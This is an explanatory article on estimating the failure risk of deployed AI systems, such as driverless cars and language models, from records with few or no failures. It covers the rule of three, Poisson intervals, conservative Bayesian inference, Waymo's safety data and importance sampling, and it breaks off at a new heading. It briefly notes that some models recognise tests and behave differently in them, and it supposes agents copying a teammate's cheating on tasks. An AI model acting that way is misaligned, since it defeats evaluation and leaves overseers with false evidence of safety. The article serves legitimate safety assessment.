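# Estimating the Failure Risk of Widely Deployed AI Systems from Few or No Failures

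## Why large-scale use reveals failures that testing misses

Estimating the failure risk of an AI system means working out how often it will cause a particular harm once people are using it, usually from a record with few or no such events. Engineers have faced this problem for decades with the software in aircraft and nuclear plants, and more recently with driverless cars. It also arises for frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose models of their time, because a developer can test only a tiny share of what hundreds of millions of users will ask.

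A failure, in what follows, is an event in which the system causes, or could directly cause, the harm that an assessor is worried about, such as a death in a crash. Exposure is the amount of use over which the assessor counts failures, in miles, trips, conversations or agent tasks (jobs that a model carries out over many steps). The failure rate is the expected number of failures per unit of exposure. It follows that

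expected failures = failure rate × exposure.

If a failure occurs on average once in 10 million conversations, the expected number in a test of 1 million conversations is 0.1, and there is about a 90% chance of seeing none. When the same system is used in a billion conversations, the expected number is 100.

Current products reach this scale quickly. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has 1.2 billion weekly users, according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). If each user had one conversation a week, the one-in-10-million failure would happen about 17 times a day. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI reported that its programming interfaces, which let other companies' software call its models, process more than 15 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) a minute. Driverless taxis operate at a smaller scale. Waymo, the largest American operator, provides more than half a million rides a week, according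 to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). At a rate of one failure in 10 million rides, Waymo's failures would be at most 20 weeks apart on average.

Estimates of failure risk also depend on how exposure is measured. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports state data showing that Waymo provided about 357,000 rides a week in California in September, and that its cars drove nearly half of their miles without a passenger. An empty car can still hit a pedestrian, so counting rides would miss much of the exposure to that harm.

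### The rule of three

Suppose a test consists of n independent trials, and the system fails each one with the same small probability p. The chance of a completely clean test is (1 − p)^n. To find out what a clean test rules out, set that chance to 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. This is an upper confidence bound on the failure rate. If the true rate were higher, the probability of seeing no failures in n trials would be less than 5%.

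With 1,000 clean test prompts, the bound is 3 in 1,000, or 0.3%. At that rate, a billion uses would produce 3 million failures. The true number may well be far lower, even zero, but the test alone cannot show that. Doubling the number of clean test prompts halves the bound.

| Clean trials | 95% bound on the failure rate | Expected failures in a billion uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3 million |
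| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 3,000 |
| 1 billion | 3 in 1 billion | 3 |

If a test as large as the planned use finds no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on expected failures during that use is still about three. Lowering that bound to one requires a failure-free test about three times as large as the planned use.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that 95% confidence in a bound means that if the failure rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%. This is easily misread as a 95% probability that the rate is below the bound, which an assessor can only calculate by starting from a belief held before the test, as Bayesian methods do.

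### Why testing cannot establish one failure in a billion hours

The best-known results on the limits of testing come from two 1993 papers about safety-critical software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli argue that software can have a failure rate even though a program does not wear out and its design faults are present from the first day. In use, the program receives a random sequence of inputs, and some of them trigger a fault, so failures occur at random even though the program itself does not change.

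The most frequently quoted requirement for civil airliners was fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours (10^-9 per hour). Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, show that this is less extreme than it sounds, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure from just one of the many critical systems on board.

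By the rule of three, showing that software meets the requirement would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or roughly 340,000 years of continuous running for a single unit. Butler and Finelli worked with a target ten times stricter, a failure probability of 10^-9 over a ten-hour mission. They found that waiting for the first failure would take more than a million years with one unit and 114 years with 10,000 units. Littlewood and Strigini showed that an observer with no prior beliefs, who has watched a program run for some period without failing, can give only even odds that it will survive another period of the same length. That observer would have to see a billion failure-free hours before expecting a median of a billion more.

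Both papers examine ways around this. One is to test, fix each fault as it appears, and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried it on data from an experiment in which a program's failure probability per input had dropped from 0.98 after the first fix to below 0.001 after the sixth. On the fitted trend, testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that returns diminish because faults that show up often get fixed early, leaving the rare ones. They cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in some 5,000 years of execution. A tester will almost never see such a fault, but it would appear about once a year across 5,000 installations running continuously.

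Another way is redundancy. If three separately written versions of a program each fail once in a million runs, and the system goes by majority vote, it should fail about three times in a trillion. This holds only if the versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson that ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others for every team. An assessor who multiplies a language model's failure rate by the miss rate of a safety filter behind it also assumes that the two fail independently, and that assumption needs the same scrutiny.

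Faster testing is the most promising of the three for language models. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system receives one input a month in service and a tester can run each input in a tenth of a second, the million years shrinks to 16 days. They set this aside because flight-control software receives ten or more inputs every second. A conversation is closer to the slow case, and a developer can run many test conversations in parallel. But a person or program still has to decide whether each output was a failure, and a larger test won't reveal a kind of failure that this judge misses. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, observed that as computing made very large simulated tests practical, the main doubts became whether the test set-up was right and whether the outputs were judged correctly.

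How much reliability anyone can demonstrate depends on the system and the evidence available. Littlewood and Strigini say in their 2011 article that they never proposed a fixed numerical limit, although people often cite their 1993 work as if it had set one. Their 1993 example of very reliable software was the Bell telephone switches, which reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. But the evidence for that reliability came from operating many copies, and it is difficult to justify such confidence before deployment. Without that confidence, they wrote in 2011, the choices are to deploy with limited confidence, not to deploy, or to set a less demanding requirement, at least at first, and defend it openly as a decision about acceptable risk.

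### The 275 million miles

In 2016 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied the same reasoning to cars. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, asked how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers. The American death rate in 2013 was 1.09 per 100 million miles. They treated each mile as a trial, with R as the probability of getting through it without a death and C as the confidence level:

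C = 1 − R^n, and therefore n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

With C at 95%, this is the rule of three. Dividing 3 by the human death rate of 1.09 × 10^-8 per mile gives about 275 million miles, which a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover. Google's test cars covered about 1.3 million miles from 2009 to 2015 without a fatal crash. By the rule of three, that record only rules out death rates more than about 200 times the human rate.

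The 275 million miles is a best case, since it assumes that nobody dies. Kalra and Paddock calculated that if the cars had the same death rate as human drivers, estimating that rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, during which about 96 people would be killed. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND's estimate of 5 billion miles to show a 20% improvement on human drivers relies on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The objection does not apply to the 275 million, which comes straight from the no-failure formula. Milder harms are much easier to assess. Reported injuries occur about 77 times per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without one would be enough.

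Waymo reports driving 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, almost exactly the distance in RAND's calculation. RAND warned that nobody could cover such distances before release, and Waymo accumulated these miles largely by running a taxi service. The data are strong for serious crashes, with 0.01 per million miles causing a serious injury or worse, compared with 0.21 for the human benchmark. They are not a direct test of RAND's question about deaths, because the comparison groups deaths with serious injuries. The comparison also counts crashes regardless of fault, so it can include a Waymo hit from behind at a red light.

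RAND's formula also assumes a constant failure rate. Zhao and colleagues point out that developers update their cars during testing and move them to new environments, and that either change can alter the rate. Bryan Reimer, an MIT researcher who spoke to Sataua, raised the same concern about Waymo, whose software and vehicles keep changing. The simple calculation is still useful as a first check. In a mailing-list discussion titled *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a researcher who revisited RAND's problem with colleagues argues for first checking a claim under ideal conditions, in which nothing changes and all the evidence is relevant, because a claim that fails even then is clearly too optimistic.

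### Three gaps between testing and use

The first gap between testing and large-scale use is in the number of uses, and the rule of three measures it. More trials will narrow this gap if they resemble real use and the assessor can recognise a failure.

The second gap is that a test set may contain a different mix of situations or inputs from the one a system meets in real use, which is called the deployment distribution. The overall failure rate is an average over the deployment distribution. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 involves an unusual combination of circumstances, and the model fails in 1% of those. The overall rate is one in 10 million, as in the opening example. If the test set contains no conversations of this type, the model can pass every test no matter how many there are, and the 3/n bound will apply to the test mix rather than to real use. Littlewood and Strigini argued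 in 1993 that test cases must be statistically representative of operational use, and that there was no way to test a program in one environment and calculate its reliability in another.

Waymo's freeway service shows that even an experienced developer can miss failures in testing. The company began offering freeway trips in California in November 2025, after years of autonomous freeway driving. Sataua reports that incidents in May 2026 led to a pause and corrective changes, and that service returned gradually from late July. On November 5, three cars entered an active construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco. Six days later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, citing this and a separate incident in which a car tried to get around highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic. Waymo says the recent incidents caused no injuries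 or collisions. The company's headline safety comparison could not have shown whether its cars handle freeway closures, because its human benchmark covers only surface streets.

The third gap is behaviour that changes because the system is being tested. The rule of three assumes that p is the same in the test and in use. If a model can recognise a test, as some language models can, the same prompt may have a different failure probability in a test than in a real conversation. A larger test or more realistic topics may not fix this, because the cues that reveal the test may still be present.

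When failures are scarce, assessors need evidence beyond a count of them. Simulation puts the system in artificial situations, including dangerous ones that would take years to arise in real use. In replay, assessors give a new model the openings of real conversations with an earlier one and examine how it continues them. A staged release increases exposure in steps, and each step depends on the record of the one before. Precursors are events in which part of the path to a harm occurred without the harm itself, such as a car entering a closed construction zone without hitting anyone. Incident reports collect failures and near misses from the field, where users and outsiders may notice what the developer did not.

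## What a record with few or no failures can prove

The rule of three works only when nothing has failed. After wide use, a system has usually failed a few times, and an assessor then needs the range of failure rates that could plausibly have produced those failures. That range is easy to calculate but very wide when there are few failures. An assessor can narrow it by adding what engineers knew about the system beforehand, but the answer may then depend more on that prior knowledge than on the record.

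### Exact intervals for small counts

When failures are rare and independent, the number that occur over a given exposure follows a Poisson distribution. If the expected number is m, the probability of seeing exactly k failures is

P(k) = e^(−m) × m^k / k!

An assessor can turn an observed count into a 95% interval for m by finding its upper and lower limits. The upper limit is the value of m at which the observed count or a lower one would have a 2.5% chance, and the lower limit is the value at which the observed count or a higher one would have the same chance. Dividing both limits by the exposure gives an interval for the failure rate. Statisticians call this interval exact because it comes from the Poisson formula rather than a normal approximation.

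| Failures observed | 95% interval for the expected number |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3.7 |
| 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 |
| 2 | 0.24 to 7.2 |
| 3 | 0.62 to 8.8 |
| 10 | 4.8 to 18.4 |
| 100 | 81 to 122 |

With no failures, the upper limit is 3.7 expected failures. The rule of three gives 3 because it puts the whole 5% chance of error at the upper end, while this interval puts 2.5% at each end. The intervals narrow slowly as failures accumulate, and after ten failures the highest plausible rate is still almost four times the lowest.

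### Waymo's record on deaths and injuries

*A Crash Course for Robotaxis*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that Waymo had driven 200 million miles with two deaths by February 2026, and describes this as a somewhat better rate than that of human drivers. That is 1.0 deaths per 100 million miles, against 1.1 for all US traffic in 2025. But two deaths are compatible with an expected number from 0.24 to 7.2, or 0.12 to 3.6 per 100 million miles. Waymo's cars could be nine times safer than average traffic or more than three times as dangerous, and two deaths would not be surprising in either case.

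Waymo acknowledges that it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths. More driving will narrow the interval only gradually. If nobody else had died by the end of June, when the total reached 271.3 million miles, the interval would still have run from 0.09 to 2.7. If Waymo's true death rate were half the national one, the interval would typically not exclude the national rate until Waymo had driven roughly 1.5 billion miles, with about eight deaths.

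The evidence on injuries is much firmer. Through June 2026, Waymo's cars were in 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, compared with 3.77 for the human benchmark, a reduction of 82%. That is about 182 crashes, when more than 1,000 would be expected at the benchmark rate. The exact interval for a count of 182 runs from about 156 to 210, so chance could move the rate by about 15% either way, far too little to explain the difference.

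A small count can also be strong evidence if the benchmark predicts a large one. Waymo's figures imply about three crashes that caused a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58. The upper limit for a count of three is 8.8, which would still be an 85% reduction. For deaths alone, the national rate predicts only 2.2 in 200 million miles. Even zero deaths would not be clearly better than that, because the upper limit for a count of zero is 3.7. An assessor also can't assume that the 95% reduction in serious injuries and deaths combined applies to deaths alone, because deaths may come from different kinds of crash.

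### Disputes over the human benchmark

In *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?*, Zipper (2026) argued in January that we do not know. That is still true for deaths. For injuries, the answer depends on whether problems with the benchmark are large enough to explain an 82% gap.

Waymo has to report any crash in which someone alleges an injury, but about 32% of injury crashes between human drivers are never reported to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. This correction is a national estimate and may not be right for each city. Without it, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower.

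Location makes a bigger difference. Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Its own crash rates in the two cities are similar, so its reduction relative to the benchmark is 90% in San Francisco but 71% in Phoenix. Waymo weights the human data towards the areas where its cars drive most, but it cannot adjust for time of day because the mileage data for human drivers are annual averages. The benchmark also includes drunk drivers and old cars. A study led by the reinsurer Swiss Re, which Waymo cites, compared Waymo's insurance claims over 25 million miles with those for human-driven cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years. Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than these newer cars and 92% fewer than human-driven cars in general, so newer cars explain little of the difference. These results don't extend to other kinds of road, because Waymo's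 cars travel only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance, as analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation, made its own comparison using about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Its researchers reviewed 736 crashes involving several companies and judged that an ordinary driver would have reported only 22% of them to the police. In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS reports that Waymo had 68% fewer of these police-reportable crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. The 68% figure is based on 64 driverless crashes and depends on the researchers' judgement. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human one. The injury result is close to Waymo's own, so Waymo's result is unlikely to be due to the company's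 choice of method.

The comparison for deaths has another flaw, which works against Waymo. Suppose two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. The crash rate is one per 200 miles, but each car has been in one crash in 100 miles, so the involvement rate is one per 100 miles. National death rates divide deaths by the miles of all vehicles, like the crash rate. Waymo's two deaths include any fatal crash that involved one of its cars, like the involvement rate. Waymo's injury figures avoid this mismatch by counting crashed vehicles on both sides of the comparison, but comparing two deaths in 200 million miles with the national rate of 1.1 mixes the two measures.

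### Who caused the crashes

Waymo's comparison counts crashes regardless of fault because the company considers fault a legal matter. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed the 78 serious crashes that Waymo reported between mid-August 2025 and mid-March 2026. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind, and in 24 of those the Waymo was stopped at a stop sign or traffic light. In another 12, a vehicle hit a stopped Waymo from a different direction. Waymo's own data fit this pattern. Its cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than the benchmark predicts, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes.

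The known deaths are similar. In January 2025, an empty Waymo waiting at a red light in San Francisco was involved in a fatal crash that, according to Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers*, was not its fault. That September, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a Waymo and was then hit by another car. Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo’s most serious crashes were Waymo’s fault* quotes a former Waymo adviser who thought the company was "apparently not at fault". FOX 4's *Pedestrian struck by 2 vehicles, including Waymo* reports that on August 7, 2026, a car in Dallas hit a man crossing the street and pushed him into an oncoming Waymo, and that he died in hospital. An assessor should not add that death to the others and divide the total by 271.3 million miles, because that mileage stops in June and does not include Dallas.

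If a failure means a death that the system caused, Waymo may have had none in those 200 million miles. The rule of three would then give an upper bound of 1.5 deaths per 100 million miles, which is still above the national rate of 1.1. A fair benchmark would be lower than 1.1, because it would also have to leave out deaths that the human driver did not cause.

There are also good reasons to keep the other crashes in the count. A car that stops unexpectedly can cause others to hit it, and 13 of the rear-end crashes involved a moving Waymo. The cars also sometimes hit people themselves. In January 2026 an empty Waymo struck a nine-year-old who was crossing the street in a school zone in Santa Monica, according to the preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) from the NTSB, the American agency that investigates transport accidents.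 Counting every crash works for comparing Waymo with human drivers, if human drivers' crashes are counted the same way. To estimate how often the software itself fails, someone has to examine each case.

### Why the prior decides when nothing has failed

Waymo's death count settles little by itself, but an assessor can use Bayesian inference to combine it with other knowledge about the cars. The assessor starts with a prior, a probability distribution over possible failure rates that expresses what the assessor believed before seeing the record. The assessor then gives each rate more or less weight according to how probable the record would be if that rate were the true one. The result is the posterior, from which the assessor can calculate the probability that the failure rate is below some limit.

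Suppose a model has completed 1,000 agent tasks without a failure. A uniform prior treats every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. The Jeffreys prior, a standard choice for such problems, puts more weight near the two ends. An optimistic assessor might choose a prior equivalent to having seen about 10,000 tasks without a failure. All three are beta distributions, which make the calculation simple. If the prior has parameters a and b and the model fails k of n tasks, the posterior mean failure rate is (a + k) / (a + b + n).

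| Prior | Average failures expected in a million tasks | Failures in a million tasks at the 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform (a = 1, b = 1) | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Jeffreys (a = 0.5, b = 0.5) | 500 | 1,900 |
| Optimistic (a = 1, b = 10,000) | 91 | 270 |

Every row uses the same record, so the 11-fold difference in the estimates comes entirely from the prior.

A record of 1,000 tasks with no failures provides little evidence for choosing between failure rates far below one in 1,000. If the true rate is one in 10,000, the chance of such a record is about 90%. If it is one in a billion, the chance is almost 100%. Because these chances are so close, the relative weight of the two rates should be nearly the same in the posterior as in the prior. The record is strong evidence only against rates well above one in 1,000.

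With ten failures in the 1,000 tasks, the uniform and Jeffreys priors would give averages of 11 and 10.5 per thousand, close enough for most purposes. The optimistic prior would give one per thousand, and its conflict with the observed rate would alert the assessor to a problem with the prior. An assessor whose record has no failures never sees such a conflict. Two failures are still too few for the uniform and Jeffreys priors to agree closely. If an assessor takes Waymo's two deaths in 200 million miles at face value, the probability that its death rate is below 1.1 per 100 million miles is 38% with the uniform prior and 51% with the Jeffreys prior.

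### Conservative Bayesian inference

Zhao and colleagues argue that problems arise when a method requires assessors to supply a complete prior distribution. Assessors can rarely defend a probability for every possible failure rate, so they choose a convenient curve, which adds unjustified assumptions. In conservative Bayesian inference, assessors state only the beliefs that the evidence supports. Many priors will fit those beliefs, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable conclusion.

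For a driverless car, Zhao and colleagues ask the assessor for three numbers: an engineering goal, ε, for the death rate per mile; the probability, θ, that the car already meets this goal before road testing begins; and a floor, the lowest physically credible death rate. The floor is above zero because even perfect software cannot prevent every burst tyre, and they set it at 10^-15 per mile. The claim to be tested is that the death rate is below a limit, p, which is less strict than the goal.

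The worst prior turns out to have only two points. The assessor has to place a probability of θ somewhere at or below the goal, and with no deaths on record the least helpful place is exactly at the goal, because a car at that rate is the least likely of the good cars to have a clean record. The remaining 1 − θ goes just above p. This is the unsafe car that is hardest to tell from a safe one, because it is the most likely of the unsafe cars to get through the test. After n miles without a death, the probability that the claim is true is at least

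θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

Setting this to 95% and solving for n gives, to a close approximation,

n = ln[19 × (1 − θ) / θ] / (p − ε)

Zhao and colleagues set p to the human death rate of 1.09 × 10^-8 per mile and the goal to a rate 100 times lower. An assessor who is 90% confident before testing that the car meets the goal needs 69 million miles without a death, compared with 275 million in RAND's calculation. With 10% prior confidence, the requirement rises to 476 million.

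| Prior confidence that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers | Miles without a death for 95% confidence that it is at least as safe |
|---|---|
| 90% | 69 million |
| 80% | 144 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 10% | 476 million |

At 50% prior confidence, the required mileage is almost the same as RAND's. The saving at 90% is less impressive in terms of odds, because the assessor starts at 9 to 1 and the driving only has to roughly double that, to 19 to 1. Most of the argument for safety therefore depends on the evidence behind the 90%, which was gathered before the driving began. If the prior confidence should have been 80%, the 69 million miles are less than half of what the assessor needs.

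With these beliefs, the method can never support a claim that the death rate is below the engineering goal, however far the car drives, because the assessor gave no reason to expect a lower rate. The worst prior also depends on the question. Zhao and colleagues warn that the prior that is most pessimistic about whether the rate is below a limit is not the most pessimistic about the average rate, and that reusing it for a different question produces errors on the optimistic side.

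### What happens after a death

The conservative method loses this advantage once a death occurs. RAND calculated that cars must drive 5 billion miles to show a 20% improvement on human drivers, with 43 deaths expected over that distance. For the same number of deaths, Zhao and colleagues find that the conservative method requires 79 billion miles, while a uniform prior requires 6.4 billion.

For a single death and a stricter limit of 4.12 × 10^-9 deaths per mile, the conservative figure is 3.9 billion miles. This is 3 to 16 times the alternatives, which range from 243 million to 1.15 billion miles. The 243 million figure is hard to defend because it is just the distance in which one death would be expected at the limit. An exact 95% bound requires 1.15 billion miles, the same as the uniform prior.

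The requirement rises so steeply because a death changes which prior is the worst. With no deaths, the worst prior places the good car at the engineering goal. After a death, it places the good car at the floor of 10^-15, where a death would be extremely unlikely, so the death counts heavily against the car being good. By the same formula, if the car that had just reached 95% confidence after 69 million miles without a death had one on its next mile, it would need about 1.5 billion further miles without another to return to 95%.

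The floor has a large effect here. In the example with the stricter limit, raising the floor from 10^-15 to 10^-12 reduces the requirement from 3.9 billion miles to about 2.2 billion. The floor makes no difference to a clean record, but an assessor who sets it casually for that reason is still making an important decision about what to do after the first failure.

With the same 90% prior, Waymo's two deaths in 200 million miles give practically no confidence that its death rate is below the human one. Someone who held only these beliefs, and counted deaths that other drivers may have caused, could no longer claim that the cars are safe, though this doesn't mean that they are dangerous. Analysts have to define a failure before they start the calculation, because reclassifying a single death afterwards can change the conclusion completely.

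### Old evidence after an update

All these calculations assume one system with a constant failure rate, but Waymo's 271.3 million miles come from many software releases. Waymo says most of these miles are recent, and that dividing the total by release would leave too few miles in each group for a useful comparison. Research on earlier safety technology, such as automatic emergency braking, also pooled different versions.

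Pooling is reasonable for estimating what Waymo has done for road safety so far, but it can hide a recent deterioration. In June, Waymo (2026) reported an 82% reduction in injury crashes over 220 million miles through March. With another 51 million miles included, the reduction is still 82%. If the injury rate had doubled over those 51 million miles, the overall reduction would have fallen only to about 79%.

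Zhao and colleagues extend their method to updates by adding one more belief, the probability that the new version is no worse than the old one. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough for 95% confidence. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no additional miles. At 99% certainty, the new version must drive about 19 million miles of its own without a death. At 80%, it must drive about 170 million, more than twice what the old version needed starting with no record.

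This counterintuitive result follows from the worst prior, which now includes the possibility that the old version was almost perfect and the new one is unsafe. Only the new version's miles can count against this possibility, because an almost perfect old version would have driven its own miles without a death. Past a certain point, more miles without a death from the old version weaken the case for the new one, because they make it more plausible that the old version was exceptionally safe and the update made it unsafe. The assessor could ignore the old version and judge the new one from scratch, but would then need separate grounds for being 90% confident in it.

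The same calculation applies when a car moves to a new city or when developers release a new version of a language model, as they do several times a year. A new model can be better on average but worse at one rare kind of request, so higher benchmark scores do not justify 99% certainty that the failure in question is no more likely than before.

### Records that leave out detail

A failure log may also contain too little detail to support the conclusions an assessor draws from it. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a safety monitor that either allows a driverless car's planned manoeuvre or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening when there is no danger or by missing a danger. The paper compares an assessor who knows which kind of failure occurred with one who knows only that something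 failed.

The two assessors reach the same conclusion when there are no failures, but their conclusions can differ greatly after one. In one case, the monitor had made about 900 billion correct decisions before failing. The assessor with the detailed log then needed about 10 trillion more correct decisions to regain 95% confidence, roughly 1,000 times as many as the assessor with the crude log. If the detailed assessor had no evidence that both kinds of failure were possible, no number of correct decisions would be enough. The beliefs that had supported confidence in the monitor allowed for one kind of failure being impossible, and that kind had just happened.

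The assessor with the crude log used conservative Bayesian inference and still got an optimistic answer, because the method guarantees the most pessimistic conclusion only for the evidence and statistical model it is given. When labels are missing, Salako and Muhammad suggest repeating the calculation for every possible combination of labels and keeping the lowest result. Two unlabelled failures, for example, have three possible combinations. Salako and Muhammad do not model the possibility that the labels are wrong.

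A language model's log might show that a filter flagged 50 conversations but not whether the model gave dangerous instructions or merely used offensive language. Mistaken labels may be an even bigger problem, because a harmful answer that nobody recognises counts as a success.

### Failures that come together

The Poisson formula and the rule of three both assume that failures are independent. If they are, a billion uses without a failure is very strong evidence against a failure rate of one in 10 million, because that rate would produce 100 failures on average. But if failures come in batches of 1,000, because one unusual event affects many users at once, the same average rate means only one batch per 10 billion uses. A billion uses would then have about a 90% chance of producing no failures.

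Salako and Muhammad calculate how confidence in a monitor's reliability changes as clean decisions accumulate, when the assessor has some doubt that failures are independent. Confidence rises at first, much as it would with independent failures, but later falls and eventually approaches zero. A very long clean run could mean that the monitor is reliable or that conditions have stayed easy, and beyond a certain length the second explanation becomes hard to exclude. The smaller the doubt, the longer the calculation that assumes independence remains usable.

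Copies of the same system can fail for the same reason. The three Waymo cars that entered the same freeway construction closure in November were running the same driving software in the same situation, so they shouldn't be counted as three independent failures. Successes can be overcounted in the same way when a developer tests a language model. Suppose the developer writes 1,000 test situations and generates 1,000 variations of each, for a total of a million conversations. If the model responds in much the same way to every variation of a situation, the test is closer to 1,000 independent trials. If there are no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is then about 3 in 1,000, not 3 in a million.

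AI agents that work in teams may also influence one another. Suppose that each of 100 agents has a 2% chance of cheating on a task when it works alone. If the agents are independent, about two will cheat in a typical run, and more than ten will almost never cheat. But the chance that at least one cheats is 87%, so if agents copy a teammate whose cheating succeeds, most runs could end with many of them cheating.

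A developer could not predict this from the 2% measured on single agents. It is safer to treat the whole team's run as one trial, which leaves far fewer trials than there are agents.

### What could justify confidence in a frontier model

Conservative Bayesian inference is useful only if the assessor can defend the prior confidence. For driverless cars, Zhao and colleagues would base that confidence mainly on simple safety subsystems, such as one that brings the car to a stop. These subsystems can work without machine learning, so engineers can verify them by established methods. The researchers do not expect the same confidence in the machine-learning parts, because nobody can yet prove those parts correct.

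Some uses of frontier models allow a similar argument. If an agent can make payments only through a program that rejects anything above $100, engineers can verify that program and be confident, without understanding the model, that the agent will not make a $1 million payment. This approach offers little protection when the harm comes from what the model says, as when it encourages a user to commit suicide. A filter could look for such answers, but it would usually be another machine-learning system.

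A second possible basis is the history of similar systems. Zhao and colleagues suggest asking what fraction of systems that passed the same checks later proved to be as safe as intended. For frontier models, that history is short. Even if 20 earlier models had passed the same evaluation and all had met the safety goal, the 95% upper bound on the fraction that miss it would be 14%. Probably no one could confirm that all 20 had met a goal of, say, one failure in 100 million conversations. The newest model may also differ from its predecessors in ways that matter, especially if it is much more capable.

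Pre-release tests and expert judgement can also inform the prior. Salako and Muhammad recommend obtaining probabilities from experts through formal procedures, like those used to assess American nuclear plants, and repeating the calculation for every value that remains defensible. The assessor must not use the same test results both to form the prior and as the record. If the model can detect that it is being tested, its good behaviour in tests is weak evidence for either purpose.

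The prior may matter less for common uses of language models than it does for cars, because test conversations cost much less than test miles. Suppose a developer wants 95% confidence that a failure occurs in fewer than one in a million conversations, and its engineering goal is 100 times stricter. With 90% prior confidence that the system meets the goal, the formula requires about 750,000 conversations without a failure. With 1% prior confidence, it requires 7.6 million. A large developer could run the additional conversations instead of arguing about the prior, as long as the conversations resembled real use and the developer had a reliable way to judge them.

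A single failure would raise the number of conversations required from 750,000 to almost 15 million, even with 90% prior confidence and a floor of one failure in a trillion conversations. For harms that must occur less than once in many billions of uses, testing on that scale is impractical even for language models, so the assessor must again rely on a prior that nobody yet knows how to justify.

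## Simulating rare crashes of autonomous vehicles

A simulator lets engineers put a driverless car's software through millions of traffic situations without endangering anyone. But if they draw those situations at random, in the proportions in which they occur in real traffic, almost every run will end safely and add very little information. If a fraction p of runs end in a crash, the relative error of the estimated crash rate after N runs is roughly

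√((1 − p) / (N × p))

If a crash happens once in a million simulated runs, estimating its probability with a relative error of 10% takes 100 million runs, of which only about 100 end in a crash.

Several methods produce far more crashes from the same amount of computing. Some only search for a failure so that engineers can fix it. Others estimate how often failures happen, which is harder because the tester must also know how likely each simulated situation is on the road. Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, argue that showing that failures exist is trivial for a system in city traffic, and that their frequency is more informative.

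### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, the tester runs dangerous situations more often than they occur and then corrects for having done so. Let P(x) be the probability of situation x on the road and q(x) the probability with which the tester draws it. Let crash(x) be 1 if the situation ends in a crash and 0 if it does not. Multiplying and dividing by q(x) leaves the crash rate unchanged:

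crash rate = Σ P(x) × crash(x) = Σ q(x) × [P(x) / q(x)] × crash(x)

The last expression is an average over situations drawn from q, so the tester estimates it by drawing N situations from q, giving each crash a weight of P(x) / q(x), and dividing the sum of the weights by N. If a situation is 1,000 times as likely under q as under P, each crash in it counts as a thousandth of a crash.

Suppose a simulated car crashes exactly when a single disturbance, such as an error in its estimate of the distance to the vehicle ahead, exceeds 4.5. If the disturbance is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the probability of a crash is about 3.4 in a million per run. Ordinary sampling then needs about 29 million runs to estimate that probability with a relative error of 10%.

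Now suppose the tester draws the disturbance from a normal distribution centred on 4.5, so that half of the runs end in a crash. The weight of a crash at disturbance x is

P(x) / q(x) = exp(10.125 − 4.5x)

which is about 1 in 25,000 at x = 4.5 and 1 in 237,000 at x = 5. Averaged over all runs, with safe runs counting as zero, the weights again come to 3.4 in a million. Their average square is about 6.1 times the square of the crash rate, which makes the relative error √(5.1 / N). Setting this to 10% gives about 510 runs, more than 50,000 times fewer than with ordinary sampling.

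In principle, the best sampling distribution draws only crashes, in proportion to their real probabilities. Every weight would then equal the crash rate, so one run would be enough to calculate it. But nobody can build that distribution without already knowing the crash rate.

### Crashes that the sampling distribution misses

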